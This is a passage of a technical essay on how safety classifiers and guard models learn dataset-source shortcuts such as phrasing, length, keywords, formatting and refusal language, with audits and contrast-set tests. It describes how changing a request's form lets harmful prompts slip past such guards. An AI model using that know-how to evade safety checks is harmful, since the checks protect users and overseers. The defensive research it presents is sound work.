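Raising the threshold doesn't fix the classifier, because its ranking is wrong. A threshold of 70% would stop it from flagging plain questions, but it would also let through every command that contains a harm cue. Precision would rise to 13.9%, the same as with the harm cue alone, but recall would fall to 40%, half the recall of the harm cue alone.

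The result is even worse on a forum where nobody writes commands. Every post falls into one of the first two rows of the table of ratios, and the classifier flags them all.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment. Command form in this example fits that definition, with the harm cue as the core feature. The definition doesn't cover the earlier case, where a classifier could learn the source even though harm predicted the label perfectly and the source added no information. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

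### Sources that contain both classes

In many training sets, the source is only partly confounded with the label, so it predicts the label imperfectly. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, and pneumonia was more common at some than at others. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, the model learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

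Tan and colleagues created the same situation with text by combining two hate-speech collections. Each collection supplied half the texts, and half of all the texts were hate speech, but hate speech was about four times as common in one collection as in the other. Guessing from the source alone was therefore right 80% of the time. They reversed the ratio for testing, so the same guess was right only 20% of the time. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group of texts was 51% in the reversed test. Discarding training examples until hate speech was equally common in both sources raised it to 61%, more than any other method they tried.

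That remedy works only if every source contains both classes. If the moderation log contains only violations, discarding some of them will still leave only violations.

The degree of confounding also affects how far a developer can trust a same-source test. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated gene data for two groups processed in two batches. Some of their datasets had no real difference between the groups, so an accurate test would have scored no better than chance. On these datasets, cross-validation, which repeats a same-source test on different splits of the data, was approximately accurate only when the batches were completely unconfounded with the groups. Where real differences existed, its estimates remained usable as long as the confounding was not too large. These results suggest that a training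 set with some sources shared by both classes is better than one with none, but a few shared sources don't make the test score trustworthy.

Even a dataset that contains both classes can have a confound if its harmful and benign examples differ in form. This may help explain why, on five datasets with both classes, Fomin found that accuracy was 12.5 points lower in held-out-source tests than in same-source ones, even though most of the dataset-dependent features he found in a probe came from single-class datasets. Removing 14 of the dataset-dependent features hardly changed the overall AUC, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop.

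### When the source is legitimate evidence

Using the source makes a classifier more accurate if the correlation between source and label also holds in deployment. In the worked example, the two-feature classifier is 4.25 points more accurate than the harm cue alone on texts that resemble the training set. But if violations stay the same and the share of commands among benign texts drops from 90% to below about 81%, the harm cue alone is more accurate.

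Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, measured both sides of this trade with medical notes. They trained classifiers to detect mentions of drug abuse in notes from two sources. One had a rate of 41.1% and the other 19.8%, probably because the two sites had selected their notes differently. An ordinary classifier was free to use this difference. A second classifier had the source as an extra input during training and, for each new note, averaged its predictions over both possible sources:

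P(y | x) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) · P(s)

The average removes any benefit the classifier could get from predicting the source. When the sources differed more in testing than in training, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect. When the difference reversed, it scored up to 0.06 lower.

This adjustment also fails when each source has only one class. Whatever the text, the training data then support only a P(harmful | x, s) of 1 for the moderation log and 0 for Alpaca. Averaging these values over the training set gives the log's share of the set, so every text gets the same score.

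Whether a text's source is evidence of harm depends on why the two are correlated. If a spam campaign keeps reusing one template, a classifier that recognises the template is useful for as long as the campaign lasts, because harmless users rarely write that way. By contrast, a forum's harmless posts share the register of the posts in its moderation log, so that register predicts harm in the training set only because the developer took the benign examples from somewhere else.

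## Surface features that reveal the source, and how to measure them

Register is one of several surface features that can reveal a text's source. Before training a safety classifier, a developer can measure each feature by giving a very simple model only that feature and checking how well it separates violations from benign examples. If the AUC is near 1.0, a classifier could use that feature alone to pass a test drawn from the same sources.

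### Length

Length is the cheapest feature to check. Word counts are usually skewed, with many short texts and a few very long ones, so it helps to work with their logarithms, which often follow something close to a bell curve. Call the average log length μ₁ in the class with longer texts and μ₀ in the other class, and call the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. A model that always guesses that the longer text belongs to the longer class then has

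AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To see why, draw one text from each class and subtract the log lengths. The difference has an average of μ₁ − μ₀ and a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₀²), and the AUC is the chance that it is positive.

Suppose the median violation has 15 words, the median benign example has 60, and the standard deviation of log length is 0.8 in both classes. About two thirds of the violations then have between 7 and 33 words, and about two thirds of the benign examples have between 27 and 134, so the classes overlap a good deal. Dividing the difference in log length, ln(60/15) = 1.386, by √(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.131 gives 1.225, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.89 for a classifier that uses only length.

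Lengths can also nearly match. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on 100 malicious instructions averaging 9.2 words and 50 Alpaca items averaging 10.3. Assuming the same spread as before and treating the averages as medians, the formula gives about 0.54. The lengths are probably close because Bianchi and colleagues generated the malicious instructions with the same model that produced Alpaca, and in a similar way.

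Length can still reveal the source when the two classes have similar averages. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compares a harmful collection averaging 86.0 characters with a benign one averaging 73.8, and reports an AUC of 0.654 from length alone. Under the formula, a gap this small can produce that AUC only if lengths vary little within each class. The formula also gives 0.5 whenever the average log lengths are equal, even if nearly all the benign texts have 10 to 20 words and the violations range from 2 to 500. A classifier could still learn that any 200-word text is a violation. Plotting both sets of lengths on one chart shows this kind of difference even when the AUC does not.

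### Questions and commands

A developer can sort prompts into questions, commands and statements with a few rules, such as checking whether the text ends in a question mark or opens with a verb. For a yes-or-no feature like "is a command", the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of each class that have the feature. In the earlier worked example, 90% of benign examples and 10% of violations were commands, so command form alone has an AUC of 0.90.

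In that example, a command signaled harmlessness, but the guard model WildGuard learned from data with the opposite pattern. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that its safe training prompts tend to be questions and its harmful ones commands. One safe prompt is "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?", while a typical harmful one is an order to write a blog post shaming a teenager.

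The same feature can indicate harm in one training set and harmlessness in another, and instruction-tuning data may help or hurt depending on the dataset it is added to. Adding Alpaca to a set like WildGuard's would supply harmless commands, which are scarce there. If Alpaca is added to a forum's moderation log instead, phrasing as a command becomes a near-perfect sign that a text is harmless.

The form of a request is easy to change without changing what it asks for. Bianchi and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn harmful questions into commands. For example, a question about breaking into a house became an order to write a guide to it. They report that safety training on questions did not generalize to commands. This suggests that a model can learn to associate harmfulness with the grammar of its training examples, although their models were chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, not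 classifiers.

### Words and topics

To find the words that go with each label, Tasawong and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), a measure that Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, had applied to a fact-checking dataset. For a word w and a label l,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Here p(w, l) is the number of times w occurs in texts labelled l, divided by the number of word occurrences in the whole dataset. The term p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that fall in texts labelled l, and p(l) is the share of all word occurrences that do.

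A made-up training set has a million word occurrences, half of them in benign texts. The word "how" occurs 5,000 times, 4,500 of them in benign texts. Its LMI with the benign label is 0.0045 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.0026. "Bicarbonate" occurs ten times, always in benign texts. It predicts the label perfectly, but its LMI is only 0.00001 × ln(1/0.5), or about 0.000007. LMI therefore ranks "how" far higher, which is useful because a classifier gains little from a word that rarely occurs.

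In WildGuard's training data, the five items most associated with the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Tasawong and colleagues then took six public benchmarks, counted how often the words associated with each label appear in them, and measured WildGuard's precision and recall on each benchmark. The first two columns below cover only the safe prompts.

| | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | Precision | Recall |
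|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

WildGuard raised almost no false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble the safe prompts in its training data. On OR-Bench, where safe prompts contain twice as many harm-associated words as safe-associated ones, it raised about three false alarms for every two correct flags. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard relies on keywords and performs worse when the distribution of those keywords shifts.

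The table supports that only in part. JailbreakBench's safe prompts have the fewest safe-associated words of all, yet precision is much higher there than on OR-Bench. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, and the OR-Bench prompts come from its hard subset, so they may be difficult for reasons other than vocabulary. XSTest is the clearest counterexample. Its harmful prompts consist of 36.2% safe-associated words and only 13.5% harm-associated ones, so a model that only counted keywords would label most of them safe, but WildGuard caught 91.5%.

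More direct evidence that keywords have some influence comes from Tasawong and colleagues, who gave WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, meaningless strings of harm-associated words, such as "controversial target from against". The guards generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, in contrast to strings of random vocabulary. A long string of harm-associated words may look like a garbled harmful request, so the test shows that the guards are sensitive to these words but not how much the words matter in a normal sentence.

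They also tried to remove the keyword effect from WildGuard's verdicts. For each test prompt X, they shuffled the words, ran the guard on the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original:

adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are associated with the label in question. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the results were:

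| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Safe-associated words, α = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Correcting for harm-associated words removed some false alarms but let more harmful prompts through, and correcting for safe-associated words did the reverse. The best F1 at any correction strength was 80.8%, a gain of 1.2 points. This is roughly the expected result if the words carry real evidence as well as a confound. A shuffled request about poisoning a neighbour still contains "poison" and "neighbour", so subtracting the shuffled version's score also removes valid evidence for flagging the request.

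A developer can train a word-only classifier instead of examining words one at a time. A common version, TF-IDF with logistic regression, counts the words and short phrases in a text, gives less weight to those that appear in many texts, and learns one coefficient for each. It trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and provides a baseline for judging larger models.

That floor can be high. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports that a word-and-character model of this kind averaged 0.868 across harm categories, a few points below a fine-tuned encoder at 0.911. On an outside test set, both lost nearly half their score, falling to 0.462 and 0.496 respectively. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that many public safety datasets have labels that a model can predict from the words alone, and that on some of them a probe scores almost perfectly after 32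 examples.

A strong word-only score is hard to interpret because some words, such as slurs, are legitimate evidence of harm, while others, such as the handle "@dani_k", are not. To help separate the two, a developer can train a second word-only model on just function words, such as "the", "of" and "to". These words have almost no connection with any content policy, so a high score can only come from style or topic. Tasawong and colleagues' list of harm-associated words for WildGuard includes "for", "of", "and" and "the", so this check would have found style or topic differences there. To check topic directly, a developer can have a language model sort a sample into a dozen subjects and then compare the classes. If cooking appears only among the benign examples and arguments between users appear only among the violations, the classifier has no examples of a harmless argument.

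### Formatting

Formatting includes line breaks, bullet points, bold type, capitals, punctuation, links and user handles. Much of it comes from the software that prepared a dataset, so people reading the texts often overlook it.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied large collections of web pages used to train language models. One of them, DCLM-Baseline, has distinctive blank lines between sentences because its makers used a particular text-extraction tool. Two others, C4 and FineWeb, look much alike, but a small language model could tell which of the two a passage came from 87.4% of the time. Removing line breaks, list markers and extra spaces lowered accuracy to 72.4%. A model that received only word counts reached 63.5%. Formatting therefore accounted for a good part of the difference between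 the collections, but not all of it.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise which of five chatbots had written an answer. When they replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

Both tests work on safety data with little change. A developer replaces every word with a placeholder, keeps the punctuation and layout, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The altered text contains almost no information about harm, so a high score suggests a confound. The developer can then strip the formatting from the original texts and rerun the word-only check to see how much of the separation between the classes remains.

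### The writing habits of the generating model

If one model wrote the benign answers in a training set, as with Alpaca or UltraChat, and a different model wrote the harmful ones, a response classifier can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues measured how easy this is with five chatbots. All five answered the same UltraChat prompts, so topic could not distinguish them.

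| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Counts of words and two-word phrases | 85.5% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Many of the clues are in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "of" less often than the other models. The first word-piece of an answer was enough to identify its source with about 50% accuracy. The high scores on paraphrases and translations suggest that the models also differ in what they include.

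Controlling length or formatting did not hide which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models for answers of at most 100 words and, separately, for plain text without formatting. Accuracy at identifying the model dropped from 96.3% to 93.0% with the length limit and 91.4% with plain text. Rewriting everything with one model, as Shire and Kim did for their benign prompts, may not hide the source either. When Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from C4 and FineWeb, their classifier still identified the source 66.0% to 83.2% of the time, depending on how freely the model could change the format.

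Some of these features pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and could tell the copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time. Benign answers generated with a new model may therefore still have some of the style of an older model whose answers it was trained on.

When Sun and colleagues used a single model and varied only how it picked its next word, a classifier could tell two methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Developers can check their own data by making a table of which models generated the examples under each label. If a model appears under only one label, a classifier can probably learn to recognise that model's text.

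### Refusal language

Response classifiers have a related problem because of how developers collect harmful and harmless answers to the same kinds of request. The harmless answers are typically refusals from a safety-trained model, while the harmful ones come from a model without safety training.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels in two training sets for guard models. WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled harmful. Guards trained on data like this tend to rely too heavily on refusal language.

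These labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But the data contain few or no responses that combine refusal language with harmful content, so training does not teach a classifier that the content decides the label. Adding answers from Alpaca or Dolly to the benign class would not help, because they rarely contain refusal language or harmful content. Overall accuracy will not reveal the problem, but a two-by-two table of refusal against harm among the responses to harmful prompts will show it as an empty or nearly empty cell.

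Feng and colleagues contrast the two sets with Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Some of these responses refuse, while others explain the risk, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation elsewhere. That variety makes refusal language a less reliable sign of the harmless class.

### Predicting the source directly

The checks so far all test for a feature that the developer already suspects. In source prediction, a model instead predicts which dataset a text came from, using any features that help.

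The idea comes from computer vision. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a model to identify which of several popular research datasets an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". The model did far better than chance, which they took as evidence that each dataset had its own bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three huge and varied datasets and reached 84.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

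As a control, Liu and He also drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection and trained the model to tell them apart. It could do so only by memorising individual images, which became impractical as the number of images grew. A developer can run the same control by splitting Alpaca randomly in two and training a model to tell the halves apart. If the model succeeds on new examples, the test has a fault, such as duplicate texts on both sides of the train-test split.

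A high score doesn't show what kind of difference the model found. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of Liu and He's result came from image resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing. When they grouped images by content, using features from a model trained to ignore such traces, the groups matched the datasets at close to chance level. Grouping without labels is a weaker test than training a classifier, so this doesn't prove that the collections have the same content, but it makes a high score poor evidence that their content differs. The distinction matters less for a safety classifier, because a trivial cue can predict the label just as well as a meaningful one.

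Source prediction works on text too. Mansour and Heckel reached 74.8% accuracy in distinguishing C4, FineWeb and another similar web collection, where guessing would again give 33.3%. On C4 and FineWeb alone, a small model was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. Reading a sample is therefore not a safe substitute for the test. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to the outputs of language models.

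With safety data, a test of whether a model can identify a text's source has to compare sources within one class. When sources differ in how much harmful content they contain, that difference helps the model tell them apart, as may have happened in Fomin's dataset-naming test. Alpaca and Dolly are both almost entirely harmless, so if a model can distinguish them, harm cannot be the reason.

### Partial-input baselines

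Researchers studying language inference developed another check, the partial-input baseline. In their task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody should be able to answer from the hypothesis alone.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it was 67.0% accurate, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts that made the labels easier to predict. To contradict a premise, they often added "no" or "nobody", or mentioned a cat when the premise described a dog. For hypotheses that followed from the premise, they used vaguer words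 such as "animal" and "outdoors". Length also helped predict the label, since half the hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks in total neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it.

Response classifiers also have two inputs, the request and the answer. Training one on the request alone shows how well the request predicts the answer's label. In WildGuardMix, at least half the responses to harmful prompts are harmless, so the request alone cannot determine the label. In a dataset that combines harmful exchanges with ordinary Alpaca records, the request could predict nearly every label, and a classifier could score well while mostly ignoring the answer. Prompts and posts have only one part, so a developer can train on the first few words instead.

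Gururangan and colleagues also used the baseline to divide the test set, calling the examples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", then tested three leading models on each group. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability. They warn against simply deleting the easy examples from the training data, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two classes.

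### What a high or low score proves

A baseline score is informative only when compared with the score from always guessing the most common label. Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier could check claims in the FEVER dataset with 61.7% accuracy without seeing any evidence, against 33.3% for guessing the most common label. In a later dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), the same kind of baseline reached 58%, only two points above the 56% from guessing. Safety data are often more lopsided. In the jailbreak collection that Cornacchia and colleagues assembled, calling everything benign would be about 96% accurate, so AUC is a better measure than accuracy.

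A high score shows that a cue exists and that a same-source test cannot rule out a classifier that relies on it, but not that the trained classifier does rely on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also draws this distinction. Testing for reliance requires changing the cue while keeping the rest of the example fixed, or changing the rest while keeping the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes tests of this kind for natural language inference. A high score from a word-only model also doesn't show whether the cue is a confound or real evidence of harm.

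A low score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of telltale features. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of SNLI with a code word added to each premise and each hypothesis. Only the two code words together revealed the label, so every partial-input baseline would fail while a full model could score perfectly. The paper also reports a milder case in the real data, where adding the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong, even though the noun looks useless to a person.

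The checking model may also be too weak to detect the source. Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not distinguish answers by GPT-4o from answers by DeepSeek-V3 on one set of prompts, with an error rate of 48.7%. A larger classifier cut the error to 30%. A small classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that a large guard model won't learn to tell the sources apart.

### An audit before training

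The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Count the examples for every combination of source and label, and do the same for the models that generated the texts. Note every source or model that appears under only one label.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, then set aside test examples for all the later steps.
3. Compare the two classes on length, on the shares of questions and commands, and, for responses, on refusals. Look at the charts and the empty cells as well as the AUC.
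4. Rank words by LMI and read the top hundred for each label. Mark the ones that have no connection with the policy.
5. Train small classifiers on words, on function words and on formatting. Then train one on all the surface features together, since several weak cues can add up to a strong one.
6. Predict the source within the benign class, and within the violations if they come from more than one place. Use a random split of one dataset as the control.
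7. Keep the test examples that the combined surface model gets wrong, and report the safety classifier's recall and false-positive rate on them separately. If there are hardly any, the test set can't distinguish a classifier that detects harm from one that detects the source, and the developer needs to collect other examples before relying on its score.

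## Experiments that change the content and keep the wording

Researchers can test whether a trained classifier relies on a cue such as phrasing by rewriting the test prompts. For example, changing the harmful question "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" to "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?" removes the harm but keeps the phrasing. Changing it to "Give me instructions for poisoning the dog next door" rephrases the question without removing the harm. A classifier that detects harm should flag only the second rewrite, while one that detects the original phrasing should flag only the first.

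*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) puts the idea formally. It divides a text's features into robust ones, which carry the meaning behind the label, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. An edit moves the robust features by some amount z_r and the spurious features by z_s. If a linear probe gives the two groups the weights w_r and w_s, its score changes by

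w_r · z_r + w_s · z_s

In an ideal harm-removing edit, z_s is zero, so any change in the score comes from the meaning. Real edits often change the form too, and they may change only some of the features that made the text harmful.

The verdict is a cruder measure than the score. The two-feature classifier from the earlier worked example gives these chances of harm, and it flags anything above 50%:

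| | Original form (not a command) | Changed form (a command) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cue present | 99.3%, flag | 64.0%, flag |
| Harm cue removed | 65.5%, flag | 2.3%, pass |

The classifier gives the harm cue and the form almost equal weight. On a log-odds scale, removing the harm cue lowers the score by 4.33, and changing the text to a command lowers it by 4.39. Neither change reverses the verdict alone (the top right cell shows the change of form), but the two together do. Someone who saw only the results of removing the harm cue and then changing the form would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores harm, because the verdict changes only at the second step. A convincing experiment therefore needs all four cells, and preferably the scores too.

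### Contrast sets

The method comes from research on language understanding. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset makers edit some of their test examples by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct label. In one task, a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes a true sentence false but keeps the rest of the wording, including any quirks a model might have learned to exploit.

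A contrast set around an example x is a sample of texts x′ with labels y′ from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d is a distance between texts and ε is small. No standard formula measures how far apart two sentences are in meaning, so Gardner and colleagues left that judgement to experts. They count a model as consistent on a set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. This is a strict standard. A model that is right 90% of the time would be consistent on only about 66% of four-text sets, if its errors were independent.

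Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and model performance fell by up to 25% even though nobody designed the edits to fool a model. One person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports a similar drop in language inference, where a model trained on 500,000 original examples scored 90.4% on original test items and 64.3% on revised ones.

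Failing a contrast set proves that a model has the boundary wrong near those examples, but passing proves much less, because nobody can write out every nearby text. Gardner and colleagues also advised against automating the edits that change a label, since in most cases that requires a model that can already do the task. Automatic rewriting can also leave traces in the text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* checks for traces of revision by training models to tell original texts from revised ones. If they succeed, a classifier might be reacting to the rewriting.

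### Probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used controlled rewrites to test safety probes whose benign class came from instruction-tuning data. They took benign prompts mainly from Alpaca and Dolly, and harmful ones from seven public collections: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongReject, MaliciousInstruct, ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval. No collection contributed more than 500 prompts. Each probe was a support vector machine that took as input a language model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt. The language models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

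In same-source tests, accuracy was above 98% for every pairing of one benign and one harmful dataset. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca plus one harmful dataset and tested them on three unseen datasets. The ranges below cover seven language models.

| Harmful training set | Same-source accuracy | Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
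| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probe on Gemma-3-27B trained with ForbiddenQuestions did worst. It was 99.4% accurate on its own training sources but missed every prompt in HarmBench. Using a larger language model did not reliably improve performance, and in the Gemma and Llama families the probe on the larger model did worse on both harmful benchmarks.

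Nearly all the errors were unfamiliar harmful requests that the probes classified as ordinary instructions. The probes still classified most of Dolly as benign, so they had not failed on new data in general.

### A word counter as the comparison

To see how much a probe gains from a language model's activations, Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers using only n-grams (single words or runs of two or three consecutive words). The classifiers' same-source accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations exceeded 95%.

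The words alone are therefore nearly enough to separate Alpaca or Dolly from a collection of harmful requests, so the same-source scores are no evidence that the probes do more than count words. The probes may still rely on something other than those words, because two methods can both score close to 100% using different evidence that agrees on the test prompts.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

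Next came the rewrites. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and kept the sentence structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased those harmless prompts, with instructions to keep the meaning but use different phrasing and sentence structures. These are the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign class:

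| Language model | Harmful source | Same-source accuracy | Harmless rewrites passed | Passed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

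The Gemma probe flagged about three quarters of the harmless AdvBench rewrites. Its contrast-set consistency, the share of original-rewrite pairs in which it classifies both prompts correctly, is therefore at most 24.4%. The results were similar with Dolly as the benign class and with two other harmful collections. Across all 24 combinations, the probes classified between 8% and 37% of the rewrites as harmless. Replacing the support vector machine with a logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference.

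Wang and colleagues write that a classifier that understood harm should do markedly worse on the rewrites. This could confuse a reader about what these percentages mean, because it is backwards. Their discussion of the paraphrases makes clear that the correct label for a rewrite is "benign", so a probe that detected harm would have labeled nearly all the rewrites benign.

They concluded that the probes had learned two kinds of surface pattern: "instructional patterns" (how a request is phrased) and trigger words. The rewrites are their evidence that the probes learned phrasing. To test for trigger words, they used XSTest, whose safe prompts include alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these safe prompts.

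Finally, Wang and colleagues used a short prompt to ask three of the language models whether each request was malicious. The models correctly classified 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Gemma-3-4B identified 98.5% of HarmBench prompts as malicious, while a probe on the same model had caught 29.5%. The model could evidently distinguish malicious requests from benign ones, but the probe had not captured that distinction.

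### How much question form explains

The wording of the original prompts may explain why the probes missed so much of HarmBench and AdvBench, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", whereas ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as does most of BeaverTailsEval. A probe trained on Alpaca and either of these question datasets could learn that questions are harmful and commands are harmless. It would then pass most of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts are mostly commands.

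Several results fit the prediction. The errors go in the expected direction and are worst for the training set made up entirely of questions. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the first layer of three language models, where little processing has taken place, and these probes reached 94 to 98% accuracy on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. If the prompts were entered as plain text, the last token of a question would usually be its question mark, so even the first layer could distinguish questions from other prompts. The first-layer probes caught only 23 to 33% of AdvBench prompts, about as few as probes on later layers did.

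Dolly doesn't fit as well with the idea that the probes detect questions. Many of its prompts are questions, including the one about hardwood and softwood, so a pure question detector would have flagged far more than the 5 to 21% that the probes did. Perhaps the probes had learned something narrower, such as questions that ask how to do something, or a mixture of question form and sensitive subject matter.

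Question form also can't explain the result with the AdvBench rewrites, because both classes in that experiment were mostly commands. Some other difference must have separated them, perhaps the typical opening phrases, the length, or the final full stop, which Alpaca's instructions normally have and AdvBench's prompts do not. It would be easy to test this by turning the AdvBench prompts into questions, or just adding the full stops, and rerunning the same probes.

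The XSTest result has a related weakness. Most XSTest prompts are both phrased as questions and full of alarming words, so they differ from Alpaca in two ways. The question form may cause some of the false alarms that Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words. Testing harmless questions with the same form but no alarming words would have separated the two explanations.

### What the paraphrases changed

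The recovery after paraphrasing is the paper's strongest evidence that form matters, since the content was harmless before and after. It is less clear which aspect of form caused the recovery. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the loss of phrasing typical of harmful prompts. But paraphrasing with GPT-4o also introduces GPT-4o's style, and the benign class in these tests was Alpaca, which another OpenAI model had written. The paraphrases may have passed because their style was closer to Alpaca's.

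People wrote the Dolly dataset, so it could help decide between these explanations. If the paraphrases also passed a probe trained with Dolly, their resemblance to machine-written text would be a less likely reason for their passing. The published paraphrase results come from probes trained with Alpaca.

A more important gap is the top right cell of the four-cell table, harmful content in a changed form. Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless rewrites but not the harmful originals. If GPT-4o had paraphrased AdvBench itself and the probes had then passed most of those harmful requests, their verdicts would clearly have depended mainly on form. If the probes had still flagged them, harm must have had considerable weight too, as it does in the worked example, where the same two edits produce the same two verdicts. The misses on unseen HarmBench and AdvBench prompts point towards form,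 but those probes were trained differently and tested on different prompts, so several things changed at once.

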